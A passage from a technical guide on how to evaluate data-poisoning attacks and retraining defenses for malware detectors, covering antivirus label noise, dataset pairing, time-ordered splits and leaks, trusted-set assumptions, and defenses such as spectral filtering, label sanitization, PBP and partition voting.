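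The most common rule in the surveyed papers labels a file malicious if at least one engine flags it. Under this rule, 41.6% of the files changed labels at least once during the year. Requiring two engines reduced this to 3.1%. The share stayed below 10% for every threshold from 2 to 31 engines, but reached 30.2% at 40. More than half of all changes in individual engines' verdicts were glitches that soon reversed, so scanning a file on three consecutive days would catch many of them.

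A stable label can still be wrong. Some engines give nearly the same verdicts as others, so five detections may provide little more evidence than one. Zhu and colleagues found a group of six engines in which any two had almost identical label histories for about 98% of the files. They also obfuscated two harmless programs, scrambling the code as companies do to protect it from copying, and about three-quarters of the engines flagged at least some of the 80 resulting versions. Such label errors affect similar files in the same way, so they are not random.

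Android labels also change. Haque and colleagues compared the verdicts behind their malware labels with newer verdicts and found that 2,985 of the 369,906 apps labeled malicious, or 0.8%, now count as benign. The share was 5.2% for apps from 2017 and 3.2% for 2018, but below 1% in every other year. In each year, the number of malicious apps without a family name equals the number that now count as benign, so checking for missing names is probably a quick way to find these doubtful labels. The comparison covers only apps labeled malicious, so it doesn't show how many of the apps labeled benign are malware.

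The threshold also affects what kind of malware a dataset contains. About 12% of LAMDA's malware has exactly four detections, the minimum, and requiring ten would remove 58% of LAMDA's malware. Anderson and Roth required more than 40 detections for malware and none for benign files, and they call the resulting dataset relatively easy. Such a dataset leaves out many of the doubtful files near the decision boundary, so experiments on it may underestimate the harm from poisoning.

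Before poisoning the data, the experimenter should rescan the files, or at least a random sample, a month or more after they first appeared. The experimenter can drop or mark files whose labels have changed, as long as the training and test data are treated alike and the number of these files is reported.

### Flipping 5% of labels when 3% are already wrong

Suppose a training set has 100,000 files, and 3,000 of them have wrong labels that the experimenter doesn't know about. The experimenter flips 5,000 labels at random. On average, 150 of these flips hit labels that were already wrong and accidentally correct them. The data now contains 2,850 old errors and 4,850 new ones, so 7.7% of the labels are wrong and not 8%. In general, if a share *p* of the labels is wrong and the experimenter flips a random share *q*, the share of wrong labels becomes

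*p* + *q* − 2*pq*.

Now suppose that a relabeling defense corrects 80% of the wrong labels, whatever their origin, but also spoils 2% of the right ones.

| Files | Label before the defense | Number | Labels the defense changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, not flipped | Wrong | 2,850 | 2,280 |
| Right at first, flipped | Wrong | 4,850 | 3,880 |
| Wrong at first, flipped | Right | 150 | 3 |
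| Right at first, not flipped | Right | 92,150 | 1,843 |

The defense changed 8,006 labels, and 6,160 of those changes, or 77%, were right. An experimenter who knows only which labels they flipped would count fewer than half as right, because only 3,883 reversed one of the 5,000 flips. They would count the other 4,123 as mistakes, even though 2,280 of those corrected labels that were already wrong before the flipping.

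The experimenter should therefore score the two groups separately. For the flipped labels, the list is enough to calculate the share that the defense reversed, here 77.7%. For the other changes, the experimenter has to examine a random sample to find out which labels were right. In a sample of 100 out of the 4,123, about 55 would be genuine corrections, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. A rescan alone is weak evidence because the engines may repeat the error that caused the wrong label, so the sample also needs some manual checking.

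After the defense, 3,386 labels are wrong, compared with 3,000 before the attack. The defense itself introduced more than half of these errors. A score that counts only reversed flips would not include them.

Real defenses are unlikely to correct natural label errors and the experimenter's flips equally well. If the antivirus engines wrongly flag a whole group of similar obfuscated programs, each program's neighbors have the same false label, and a defense that compares neighbors will miss the errors. The same defense could easily find flips scattered at random, so its success on those flips would be a poor guide to how well it corrects natural errors.

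Test labels need checking too. If 3% of them are wrong, a perfect detector would appear to be only 97% accurate. A whole test set is too large to check by hand, but a targeted attack may involve only a few dozen files, and the experimenter should verify the label of each one.

### Which datasets to combine

An experimenter should use at least two datasets that share no files or near-copies, come from different collectors and cover different periods. At least one should contain several thousand malicious files from the past three years. The experimenter should run the whole comparison separately on each dataset, because merging them would create the source bias described above.

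For Windows, EMBER2024 and SOREL-20M are a good pair. More than four years separate them, and their labels come from different processes, although some of the same antivirus companies may have influenced both. BODMAS could replace SOREL-20M if computing power is limited, since it has only 134,435 files. EMBER 2018 pairs less well with SOREL-20M because the two cover much of the same period and may share files.

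The choice is harder for Android. LAMDA extends to 2025 but has only 817 malicious apps from 2024 and 2025, too few to serve as the recent dataset. Its apps from 2013 to 2022 could serve as the older dataset, and the roughly 256,000 Android apps in EMBER2024 as the recent one. Both rely on VirusTotal for their labels, so they may share some errors. EMBER2024 also represents Android apps only by general features such as byte frequencies and strings, so testing a detector that uses permissions, such as Drebin, requires downloading the apps and extracting the permissions.

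Drebin is still useful for reproducing older experiments, with Genome left out as a separate test. If a defense works on Drebin but fails on newer apps, the experimenter should report both results instead of averaging them. The newer apps should count for more when judging whether to use the defense today.

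## Splitting the data without leaks

A detector has to classify files that appear after it is trained, so an experiment should test it on files newer than any it was trained on. A leak gives a model or a defense information that a real defender would not have had at the time. Most leaks make a detector look better than it is. In a poisoning experiment, they can also hide the damage from an attack or give a defense clean labels that the threat model does not allow.

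### The steps in order

The dates below show one way to divide EMBER2024, whose files run from September 2023 to December 2024.

1. Remove duplicates from the whole dataset, keeping the earliest copy of each file.
2. Sort the files by the date on which a defender could first have collected them.
3. Set aside the latest files (August to December 2024) as the test set, and leave it untouched until the final evaluation.
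4. Set aside May and June 2024 as the validation set, for choosing the model's settings and its detection threshold. Leave out July.
5. From the remaining months (September 2023 to April 2024), draw the trusted set, plus a random tenth of the files as a same-period test set.
6. Poison the rest, which is the training set.
7. Fit feature selection and scaling on the poisoned training set, and train the model.
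8. Choose the settings and threshold on the validation set, then run the finished model once on both test sets.

The clean model goes through the same steps except the sixth. July stays empty because labels take time to stabilize. A defender who waits 30 days for a rescan doesn't have all of June's labels until the end of July, so a detector deployed on August 1 could not have used files newer than June's.

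The second step requires choosing a date, and Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, compared the options for Android apps. The date inside an app's code is supposed to show when the app was built, but attackers can easily change it, and Android development kits released after 2016 remove it by default. For a detector that guards an app store, they recommend the date of upload to that store. The date of first submission to VirusTotal was a poor substitute in their data. Its average monthly similarity to Google Play's upload dates was only 0.13 to 0.23, where 1 means identical. Windows programs have no single store, so the date of first submission is probably the best available.

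### Why random splits flatter a detector

Many published experiments use ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data at random into ten parts and tests on each part a model trained on the other nine. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, explain why this inflates the results. Malware comes in families of similar programs, and a random split tends to put some members of every family into the training set. A detector in real use also meets families that didn't exist at the time of its training. They propose three constraints for a realistic test:

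- Every training file must be older than every test file.
- In each test period, such as a month, the malware and the benign files must come from the same dates. The same should hold for the training data.
- The share of malware in the test set must be close to its share in actual use.

They measured the effect of breaking these constraints on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, using 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. Both teams tested Drebin. The first also tested MaMaDroid, which models how an app's functions call one another, and the second also tested DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses Drebin's features. The table gives F1 scores with 10% malware in both the training and test sets.

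| Split | Drebin, to 2016 | MaMaDroid, to 2016 | Drebin, to 2018 | DeepDrebin, to 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Test includes files older than the training files | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Malware and benign files from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Time-ordered, training on 2014 only | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

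Drebin's score falls by more than a third when it is trained on older apps and tested on newer ones. Leaks probably don't explain the whole gap, because the time-ordered models trained on one year of apps, while the cross-validated models trained on nine-tenths of the apps from all years. The gap also depends on how long the model is tested without retraining. Mismatched periods raised Drebin's score above the time-ordered result in the shorter dataset but lowered it below that result in the longer one, so subtracting a fixed amount can't correct for the mistake.

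A single time-ordered split can mislead too. Chow and colleagues trained detectors on one year of apps and tested them on the next, for four pairs of years between 2014 and 2018. On one of their two datasets, Drebin's F1 scores over the test years were 0.71, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.80. MalScan, which analyzes the graph of function calls in an app, scored between 0.42 and 0.53 on the first three pairs but beat Drebin on the last with 0.83. Someone who tested only the last pair would have picked the detector that did worse on the other three. Rankings of defenses could also change with the split, so the experimenter should repeat the experiment with three or four cutoff dates and report each result as well as the average.

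### How much malware the test set should contain

The share of malware in the test set doesn't affect the detection rate or the false positive rate, but it does affect the F1 score through precision, the share of alarms that are correct. If *m* is the share of malware, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *md* / (*md* + (1 − *m*)*f*).

Suppose a detector finds 90% of malware, and a poisoning attack raises its false positive rate from 1% to 5%.

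| Malware in the test set | Precision before the attack | Precision after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.9% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 98.9% | 94.7% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 99.4% |

The attack produces five times as many false alarms in every row. Precision falls by 24 points with 10% malware but by only half a point with 90%, so a reader of the second result would hardly notice the attack. Pendlebury and colleagues measured how far the share of malware in the test set can distort a score. When they split the data in time order and trained Drebin on 90% malware, its F1 score was 0.45 on a test set with 10% malware and 0.94 on one with 90%.

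They settled on 10% for Android because published estimates ranged from about 6% to 18.8%. Kan and colleagues warn against treating 10% as a universal benchmark, and both teams note that malicious files are the majority in some settings, such as records of software downloads. An experimenter with a balanced dataset like EMBER2024 can measure *d* and *f* on all the test files and calculate precision for several plausible values of *m*, instead of discarding files to reach a realistic share. The training set is different because a defender can adjust its share of malware to get a better detector.

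### Leaks that sorting by date doesn't stop

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences. They found at least some sampling bias in 90% of the papers, meaning the data didn't represent the files a detector would scan. They also found at least some data snooping in 73%, meaning training used information that would be unavailable in practice.

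Splitting can't remove sampling bias, because the training and test sets share it. *Dos and Don'ts* showed this with 10,000 benign apps from Google Play. Drebin detected 96.4% of the malware when it came from Chinese app stores and 84.6% when it came from Google Play, like the benign apps, although accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. Chow and colleagues swapped the sources of the two classes between training and testing. Drebin's F1 score was 0.90 without the swap and 0.08 with it, so the detector had mostly learned to recognize markets. Researchers therefore have to match the two classes by source before splitting the data.

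Data snooping takes three forms in the review. Temporal snooping ignores the dates of files, as cross-validation does. Test snooping uses the test set before the final evaluation, for instance to choose features or a threshold. Selective snooping cleans the data using knowledge that a defender would lack, for example by leaving out apps that too few antivirus engines flag.

*TESSERACT*, by Pendlebury and colleagues, excludes apps with one to three detections, which make up about 13% of AndroZoo. This is sound because nobody knows the right label for these apps, but a detector in use would still have to classify them. The experimenter can keep them as a separate group and count how many the clean and poisoned models each flag.

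Feature selection can leak information from the test data or from the clean version of the training data. Selecting features on the whole dataset shows the model which features matter in the test period. Manca, Minnei and colleagues avoided this in *A Comparative Analysis of Active Learning Strategies for Android Malware Detection* by keeping the 10,000 features that were most frequent in their training apps, which dated from 2017 to 2019, and testing on apps from 2020 to 2022. A poisoning experiment must also select features after the poison is added, because the attack may change which ones are selected. In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) found that adding less than 5% carefully made poison samples to the training data led LASSO, a common selection method, to choose features of PDF files almost at random. Selecting features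 on the clean data protects the poisoned model from this harm and makes the attack look weaker than it is.

The same applies to scaling. Suppose the largest clean file is 10 MB and the experimenter divides all file sizes by the maximum. If one poisoned file is 1,000 MB, every clean file's scaled size falls between 0 and 0.01, and the detector can barely use file size any more. Scaling before poisoning would hide this effect. If a defense removes files, the experimenter should refit the selection and scaling on the remaining files.

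### Who may use clean labels

The validation files are the newest labeled files the defender has, and they come from the same sources as the training files. An attacker who is active shortly before the detector's release can poison them at least as easily as the training files. Keeping them clean in the experiment therefore assumes that somebody has verified them.

A poisoned validation set can weaken a detector even if the model itself is sound. Suppose the defender has 10,000 benign validation files and sets the threshold so that 1% of them raise an alarm. The attacker gets 100 malicious files into the set with benign labels, and the model correctly gives them the highest scores. The defender now allows 101 alarms among 10,100 supposedly benign files, and the mislabeled malware accounts for 100 of them. Only one truly benign file may raise an alarm, instead of 100, so the threshold is much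 higher than intended and the detector misses more malware.

Clean validation labels also help in choosing a model's settings. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, studied regularization, which limits how closely a model fits its training data. On image data, the best amount of regularization grew with the amount of poison. Models with fixed regularization looked more fragile than models tuned on a small trusted validation set. Experiments that give the poisoned model the clean model's settings, as Yang and colleagues' Bi-Iocane tests did, may therefore overstate the harm, though a defender without trusted labels can't tune this way.

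A defense may tune on clean validation labels only if the threat model assumes the defender has them, and those labels should then count toward its trusted set. If a defense supposedly needs 100 trusted files but sets its cutoff for suspicious files using 20,000 clean validation labels, it has used 20,100 trusted files. The experimenter should run the comparison both with a small verified validation set and with one poisoned at the same rate as the training data.

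The size of the trusted set needs checking too. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) lists how much trusted data existing defenses, mostly for images, assume. Some need 100 verified examples, several need 1,000, and one uses 20% of the training data. At the 10 hours per malicious program that Raff and Nicholas cite, verifying 1,000 malicious programs would take one analyst 10,000 hours, or more than five working years. Labeling each program only as malicious or benign would be quicker, but a trusted set of 20% is hardly realistic for a large malware collection.

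Step 5 draws the trusted set before the poisoning, which assumes perfect verification. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan et al., 2022) tested what happens to defenses for image classifiers when this assumption fails. With 100 clean trusted images, one detector of poisoned images found 99.95% of the poison. When one of the 100 was replaced with a poisoned image, it found only 3.11%. Another defense cut the success rate of a backdoor attack from 97.4% to 12.6% with 1,000 clean images, but only to 81.8% when eight of them were poisoned. A method that learns from mislabeled data was less sensitive. Its accuracy fell from 91.2% to 81.8% when 20 of its 100 trusted labels were wrong, still above the 70.0% without any defense.

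Such contamination is likely if the trusted files come from the poisoned collection. When 1% of the data is poisoned, a random draw of 100 files has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one poisoned file. Manual inspection might not help much. Han and colleagues report that professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images that kept their correct labels. If malware analysts missed the same share, the probability would still be 58%. After testing with a clean trusted set, the experimenter should therefore repeat the test with one poisoned file among the trusted ones, and then with a few more.

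### Dating the poison

Poisoned files need dates as well. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) measure an attack's timing by its earliness and duration. Earliness is the time from the first poisoned sample to the end of data collection, and duration is the time from the first poisoned sample to the last, inclusive. If a defender collects data from January to June and poison arrives in April and May, the earliness is three months and the duration is two. Wang and Feizi assume that attackers can't set the dates directly. This is plausible for the date a collector first sees a file, but not for a date stored inside the file.

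Experimenters who scatter poison at random over the training set implicitly assume that the attacker was active from the first month. Suppose the training set contains 10,000 files from each month from January to June, and the attacker flips 600 labels. If the flipped labels are spread evenly, they affect 1% of each month's files. If the attacker began in June, they affect 6% of June's files and none from earlier months. A defense that compares months might detect the June poison, but that poison also resembles the later test files more closely. Because the overall poisoning rate is 1% in both cases, experimenters should test both and report when the poisoning started and how long it lasted.

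An attacker can't use files that don't exist yet. For example, a poisoned copy of a program that first appeared in March can't be dated before March. The attacker also must not use the test set to choose a trigger or target, because that would be data snooping.

### Copies of a targeted file on both sides

In most experiments, near-copies of a test file in the training set are a leak. But a targeted attack like Bi-Iocane works by adding mislabeled near-copies of the target to the training set, so those copies belong there, while the unaltered target stays in the test set. Only these poisoned copies should be exempt from the rule against near-copies.

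Correctly labeled copies are harder to deal with. Yang and colleagues randomly split their files into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, and took their 60 targets from the test set. That is reasonable for malware that the attacker hasn't released yet. But if the attacker wants a detector to flag a competitor's well-known program, the defender has probably already collected that program and older versions of it, with the right label. Leaving these files out of the training set removes evidence that counteracts the poison, so the attack may look stronger than it would be in practice.

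For benign targets, the experimenter should therefore run the attack with and without the earlier versions in the training set. For malicious targets, the experimenter can split relatives by date, keeping those that appeared before the cutoff in the training set with their labels and excluding later ones. The poison can be older than the target's first public appearance if the attacker wrote the target, but the experimenter should state the assumed head start in the threat model.

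### Separating drift from poison

A detector gets worse over time even without an attack, because of concept drift. To measure the harm from poison, the experimenter has to test the clean and the poisoned model on the same later files. The same-period test set from step 5 then shows how much drift contributes. Here is an invented example with 1,000 malicious files in each test set and thresholds that give every model a false positive rate of 1%:

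| Model | Same-period malware flagged | Later malware flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 950 | 800 |
| Poisoned | 900 | 680 |
| Defended | 930 | 760 |

The clean model's detection rate falls from 95% to 80% on the later files, so drift accounts for a drop of 15 percentage points. The poisoned model's rate on those files is 68%, so poison accounts for another 12 points. Comparing the poisoned model's 68% with the clean model's original 95% would wrongly attribute all 27 points to the attack.

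This mistake also makes the defense look less effective than it is. On later files, the defense recovers 80 of the 120 detections lost to the poison, or two-thirds. Measured against the original 95%, it would seem to recover only 80 of 270, or 30%, because cleaning old data can't help a detector recognize malware that appeared afterwards.

The poison lowers the score by 5 points on the same-period files but by 12 on the later ones. In this example the poison does more harm where the detector is already weak, and a test without later files would miss more than half of the damage. The poison can also do less harm on later files, for instance if it involves a malware family that has since died out. The experimenter should report both columns.

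Testing all models on the same files also lets you compare individual verdicts. A net loss of 120 detections might be 140 files that only the clean model flags and 20 that only the poisoned model flags. If most of the 140 belong to one family, the attack mainly affects that family, which the overall detection rate doesn't show.

### When a random split is defensible

A random split is the right choice for the same-period test set, which measures performance without drift. It is also acceptable for older collections that lack trustworthy dates, and for a first check of whether an attack works at all. The Bi-Iocane tests are informative as a first check because the clean and poisoned models shared the same random split and the clean models had classified every target correctly. It is still unknown how well the attack would work on a detector trained only on older files.

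Pendlebury and colleagues point out that, even without drift, cross-validation gives valid results only if two of the three constraints hold: the malware and benign files must come from matching periods, and the test set must have a realistic share of malware. The experimenter should also keep near-copies of a file on the same side of the split, except for the poison in a targeted attack.

Leaks from a random split can inflate the poisoned model's score more than the clean model's. With such a split, most test files have correctly labeled relatives in the training set, and these relatives may outweigh the false labels. When that happens, the attack looks weaker and the defense has less damage to repair.

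## How retraining defenses work and what they assume

Retraining defenses can delete suspect files, relabel them, repair the finished model or limit how much any one file can influence a verdict. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses, most of which were tested on images. Nearly 60% of the defenses examine or repair a model after training, and about a third work during training. The papers hardly ever report how much computation the defenses need, and they differ widely in how much information they give the defender. Two defenses can therefore have similar success rates even though one relied on far more information.

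### Filtering out suspicious files

A filtering defense gives each training file a suspicion score, deletes the files with the highest scores and trains a new detector on the rest. Isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, repeatedly splits the files at a random value of a random feature until each file is alone. Unusual files are usually isolated after a few splits, so files with a low average number of splits over many rounds are considered suspicious. Clustering filters group similar files and delete groups or individual files that don't fit.

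Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for poison inside the trained model:

1. Train a neural network on the poisoned data.
2. For each file *x* with a given label, record its representation *R*(*x*), the list of numbers that the file produces in one of the network's later layers.
3. Calculate the average representation *R̄* for that label, and find the direction *v*, a vector of length 1, along which the representations vary most around *R̄*.
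4. Score each file by how far it lies from the average in that direction: *τ*(*x*) = ((*R*(*x*) − *R̄*) · *v*)².
5. Delete the files with the highest scores from each label, and train again from scratch.

Suppose five files are labeled benign and each file's representation has two numbers. Two clean files are at (0, 1), two are at (0, −1), and a poisoned file is at (5, 0). The average is (1, 0), and the files vary most along the first number. The poisoned file scores (5 − 1)² = 16 and each clean file scores 1, so the filter deletes the poisoned file. But if the poisoned file is at (1, 0), the files vary most along the second number. Each clean file still scores 1 and the poisoned file scores 0, so the filter deletes clean files first.

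Tran and colleagues prove that the score separates the two groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6*σ*²/*ε*. Here *σ*² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction, and *ε* is the poisoned share of the files with that label. This condition requires the averages to be at least 7.7*σ* apart when *ε* is 10%, and 24.5*σ* apart when it is 1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the filter may work with less separation, but a smaller share of poison is still harder to find unless it differs more from the clean files.

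The defender also has to guess an upper bound on the number of poisoned files, and the filter deletes 1.5 times that number from each class. With a bound of 1,000 in a two-class malware dataset, it deletes 3,000 files, and at least 2,000 of them are clean if the bound is correct. Losing unusual but legitimate programs could raise the false positive rate.

The share of poison a filter finds can't substitute for testing the defended model. In an image test with 250 poisoned pictures, the filter missed 57, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the clean model's 1.2%. Leftover poison can do more harm in other settings. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) measured an attack success rate on Android malware of 99.7% at a 5% poisoning rate and 82.9% at 0.5%. A filter that found nine-tenths of the poison at the 5% rate might therefore leave most of the damage in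 place.

Malware detectors raise another difficulty because many consist of decision trees, which have no learned representation. Tran and colleagues found that the backdoor signal was too weak to detect in the raw images. Utomo and colleagues applied the spectral score to 32 selected features of Windows programs. They also tested a clustering filter and isolation forest, the outlier detector that caught all the poison with rare trigger values. On EMBER 2018 with 1% poison, isolation forest found none of the poison when the trigger's values often occurred together in benign files. Without a defense, this attack succeeded 86.9% of the time.

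The other filters followed the same pattern across EMBER 2018 and EMBER2024. The spectral filter found 59% to 98% of the poison with two conspicuous types of trigger, but only 1% to 10% with two less conspicuous types. The clustering filter found 64% to 77% with the conspicuous types and 27% to 44% with the less conspicuous ones. Utomo and colleagues did not report how detectors performed after retraining on the filtered data.

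### Relabeling files by their neighbors

A relabeling defense keeps every file but changes labels that disagree with those of similar files. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, find the *k* training files nearest to each file. They give the file the most common label among these neighbors if the share of neighbors with that label is at least a threshold *η*.

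Suppose a detector again counts suspicious API calls. Four benign files contain 1, 2, 4 and 8 calls, and five malicious files contain 9, 11, 13, 16 and 18. An attacker labels the file with 16 calls as benign. The defender sets *k* to 3 and finds every file's neighbors before changing any labels. The table shows the file with the false label and the two files on either side of the boundary.

| Calls | True class | Training label | Labels of the three nearest files | New label, *η* = 0.5 | New label, *η* = 1 |
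|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Benign | Benign | 2 malicious, 1 benign | Malicious | Benign |
| 9 | Malicious | Malicious | 2 malicious, 1 benign | Malicious | Malicious |
| 16 | Malicious | Benign | 3 malicious | Malicious | Malicious |

With the lower threshold, the defense corrects the attacker's label but mislabels the file with 8 calls, which had been labeled correctly. One of the nine labels is still wrong, but the new error does more harm. Before relabeling, a learner that picks the cutoff with the fewest training errors would choose 8.5 despite the flipped label and classify every file correctly. After relabeling, it chooses 6 and flags a benign file.

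The higher threshold, *η* = 1, avoids that mistake, but it can correct a false label only if all three neighbors disagree with it. If the attacker also flips the label of the file with 18 calls, *η* = 0.5 corrects both flips and *η* = 1 corrects neither. If the attacker flips the labels of the files with 13, 16 and 18 calls, *η* = 0.5 corrects one flip but makes three correct labels wrong, leaving five wrong labels instead of three. Relabeling therefore works best on scattered errors far from the boundary and can spread errors that are close together.

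Paudice and colleagues tested the defense on cancer, handwritten digit and spam data. Flipping 20% of the training labels, chosen to do as much damage as possible, multiplied the error of a linear classifier by 2.8, 6.0 and 4.5 respectively. With relabeling, the error was about the same as with clean training data, apart from a slight increase for digits. Relabeling also slightly increased the error when there was no attack. They chose *k* using 100 trusted validation examples, an unusually large number for a training set of 100. A larger *k* worked better against heavy poisoning and a smaller one against light poisoning, so a defender without trusted data would need some idea of the poisoning rate to choose *k*.

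LSD and CSD, which Taheri and colleagues tested on Android malware, also correct labels. Label correction doesn't suit a clean-label backdoor, because the poisoned files are benign and already correctly labeled. Relabeling them as malicious might break the link between the trigger and the benign class, but it would make their labels false.

### Repairing a trained network

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small trusted set. It doesn't require the original training data, so a company could use it on a detector it bought. However, clean files don't contain the trigger, so training on them may do little to change how the network responds to it.

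PBP, a method from Nguyen and colleagues, is designed to find and disrupt the parts of the network that respond to the trigger. It relies on batch normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through a network and record their average and variance during training. Poisoned files affect these recorded statistics.

First, the defender trains a new network from scratch on the trusted set. The training penalizes wrong verdicts, and it also penalizes differences between the two networks' internal averages and variances:

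loss = classification loss + *α* × alignment loss.

The second term pushes the new network to resemble the poisoned one and, if the idea works, to reproduce its backdoor. PBP uses the new network only to identify suspect weights, which are those with the largest gradients and therefore the most effect on this combined loss.

Second, the defender adds random noise to the weights of the poisoned network and fine-tunes the network on the trusted set. On every other round, PBP reverses the updates to the suspect weights, moving them in the direction that increases the classification loss. The ordinary rounds in between preserve the network's performance.

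Nguyen and colleagues tested PBP on EMBER against the SHAP-guided backdoor that Severi, Meyer and colleagues published in 2021. They also tested it on Android apps against Jigsaw Puzzle, a backdoor that protects one malware family. The trusted set was 10% as large as the training set. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the accuracy on ordinary files.

| Data and poisoning rate | No defense | Plain fine-tuning | PBP |
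|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, 0.5% | 99.2%; 99.0% | 99.5%; 99.1% | 17.8%; 96.6% |
| Windows, 5% | 99.4%; 99.0% | 99.9%; 99.1% | 17.6%; 96.4% |
| Android, 0.5% | 82.9%; 98.5% | 81.5%; 98.6% | 3.8%; 96.8% |
| Android, 5% | 99.7%; 98.6% | 100.0%; 98.6% | 0.9%; 96.9% |

Plain fine-tuning fails in every row. PBP works much better, but it isn't always the best repair. At a 2% poisoning rate on Android, another defense, feature shift tuning, reduced attack success to 0.01% with 98.6% accuracy, compared with 4.7% and 96.6% for PBP. But at a 0.5% poisoning rate, it left attack success at 81%.

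The Windows results are harder to interpret because 70.2% of the triggered malware also got past the clean model, so most of it would have evaded detection without any poisoning. PBP reduced the evasion rate to about 17%, far below the clean model's, so it did more than remove a backdoor. It also made the detector more likely to classify files as malicious. At a 1% poisoning rate, accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points on a test set that was half benign, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to extra false alarms. If all the additional errors were false alarms, the false positive rate rose by 4.8 points, from about 1% to nearly 6%.

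PBP lost more accuracy when the trusted set was only 1% the size of the training set, which the paper's abstract presents as sufficient. On Android with 0.5% poison, PBP cut attack success to 2.9%, but accuracy fell from 98.5% to 91.3%. Since 90.1% of the apps were benign, a program that never flagged anything would have been almost as accurate. Further ordinary training can recover some accuracy. With the 10% trusted set, 20 more passes through the data raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.2%, while attack success rose only from 3.8% to 5.7%.

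PBP needs no information about the trigger or the poisoning rate, but its settings affect how well it works. The paper recommends values for *α* and the noise level after comparing attack success rates, which a real defender couldn't measure without the trigger. All the tests also assume that the trusted set is clean.

### Finding clean-label poison without trusted data

Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, first tested another repair method, selective amnesia, on a detector of botnet traffic. Selective amnesia trains a network on random labels until it forgets both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with trusted data. A trusted set equal to 1% of the training data didn't stop the attack, and one equal to 5% reduced the attack's success rate from about 65% to 30%.

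Because experts have to verify trusted files, the team designed a defense that needs none. It uses the fact that a clean-label attacker hides the trigger in files labeled benign:

1. Fit a decision tree to find the features that best separate the classes. For EMBER, the team kept 16 of about 2,300.
2. Group the benign files by their values for these features. Files that share a trigger should end up close together.
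3. Assume that the largest group is clean, and train a detector on it together with all the malicious files.
4. Measure the detector's loss, a score for how badly its predictions fit the labels, on each remaining group. Add the 5% of groups with the lowest loss to the training data, and train again.
5. Repeat until the training data contains 80% of the groups. Discard the rest, or keep them but patch their most important features with values taken from accepted files. Then train the final detector.

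The team tested the defense on 60,000 EMBER files with a tree-based detector, running each attack variant twice. Discarding groups reduced attack success from 34.3% to 7.0% at a 1% poisoning rate and from 98.7% to 6.2% at 4%. At 2%, it fell only from 59.4% to 21.0%, which may be due to chance because there were so few runs. A different rule, which identifies groups whose loss drops sharply once they are added to the training data, reduced success to between 5.6% and 7.0% at all four poisoning rates tested.

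Patching preserves more data, but in malware tests it increased attack success from 59.4% to 68.2% at a 2% poisoning rate. Against a stealthier trigger at a 1% rate, patching with the loss-drop rule increased attack success from 9.1% to 36.0%. The random values might make the detector rely less on features that would have exposed the triggered malware, although Severi and colleagues did not test this. Patched detectors had a false positive rate of about 1.7%, compared with 2.0% to 2.4% when the defense discarded groups. The results tables don't give the undefended detector's rate, so they don't show how many of these false positives the defense caused.

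The defense depends heavily on the threat model, because it never checks files labeled malicious. It would accept all of AndroVenom's poison, which consists of benign apps with malicious labels. It may also fail if the largest benign group contains poison or if the poisoned files don't form groups. Severi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could scatter the poison by mixing important and unimportant features in the trigger, though this would probably make the attack less effective.

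### Splitting the data and voting

Deep Partition Aggregation limits the effect of poisoned files without identifying them. The defender uses a fixed rule to divide the training files into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and classifies each new file by a vote of the models. The rule places each training file based only on that file, so adding or deleting one affects a single part and can change at most one vote. If the rule doesn't use labels, flipping a label also changes at most one vote. Training must also be repeatable, with fixed random seeds, or votes could change by chance.

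Suppose 8 of 11 models call a file malicious and 3 call it benign. One change to the training data could make the vote 7 to 4, and two changes could make it 6 to 5. Three changes could make it 5 to 6 and reverse the verdict. The verdict is therefore safe against any two changes. In general, if the winner has *a* votes and the other class has *b*, the verdict is safe against *r* changes as long as

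*a* − *r* > *b* + *r*, or *r* < (*a* − *b*)/2.

The guarantee applies to one file at a time, so testing it against a backdoor requires counting the votes on malware files that contain the trigger. It means only that the poison didn't change the verdict, which may have been wrong even without it.

With 250 models, even a unanimous vote is safe against only 124 changes. An attacker who adds 1,000 files to a clean training set of 100,000 far exceeds that limit. Covering 1,000 changes would take at least 2,001 models, each trained on about 50 files, and all of them would have to agree. Severi and colleagues report that 250 models on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, gave a guarantee for half of the images against nine insertions or deletions, or 0.018% of the training set.

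Voting might still work against attacks larger than the guarantee allows, since the guarantee covers the worst possible poison and real poison is usually less efficient. An experimenter should report the share of verdicts with a guarantee separately from the measured attack success rate against the voting models. Training each model on a small part of the data also lowers accuracy, especially if malware is scarce and some families appear in only a few parts.

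### Unlearning the poison

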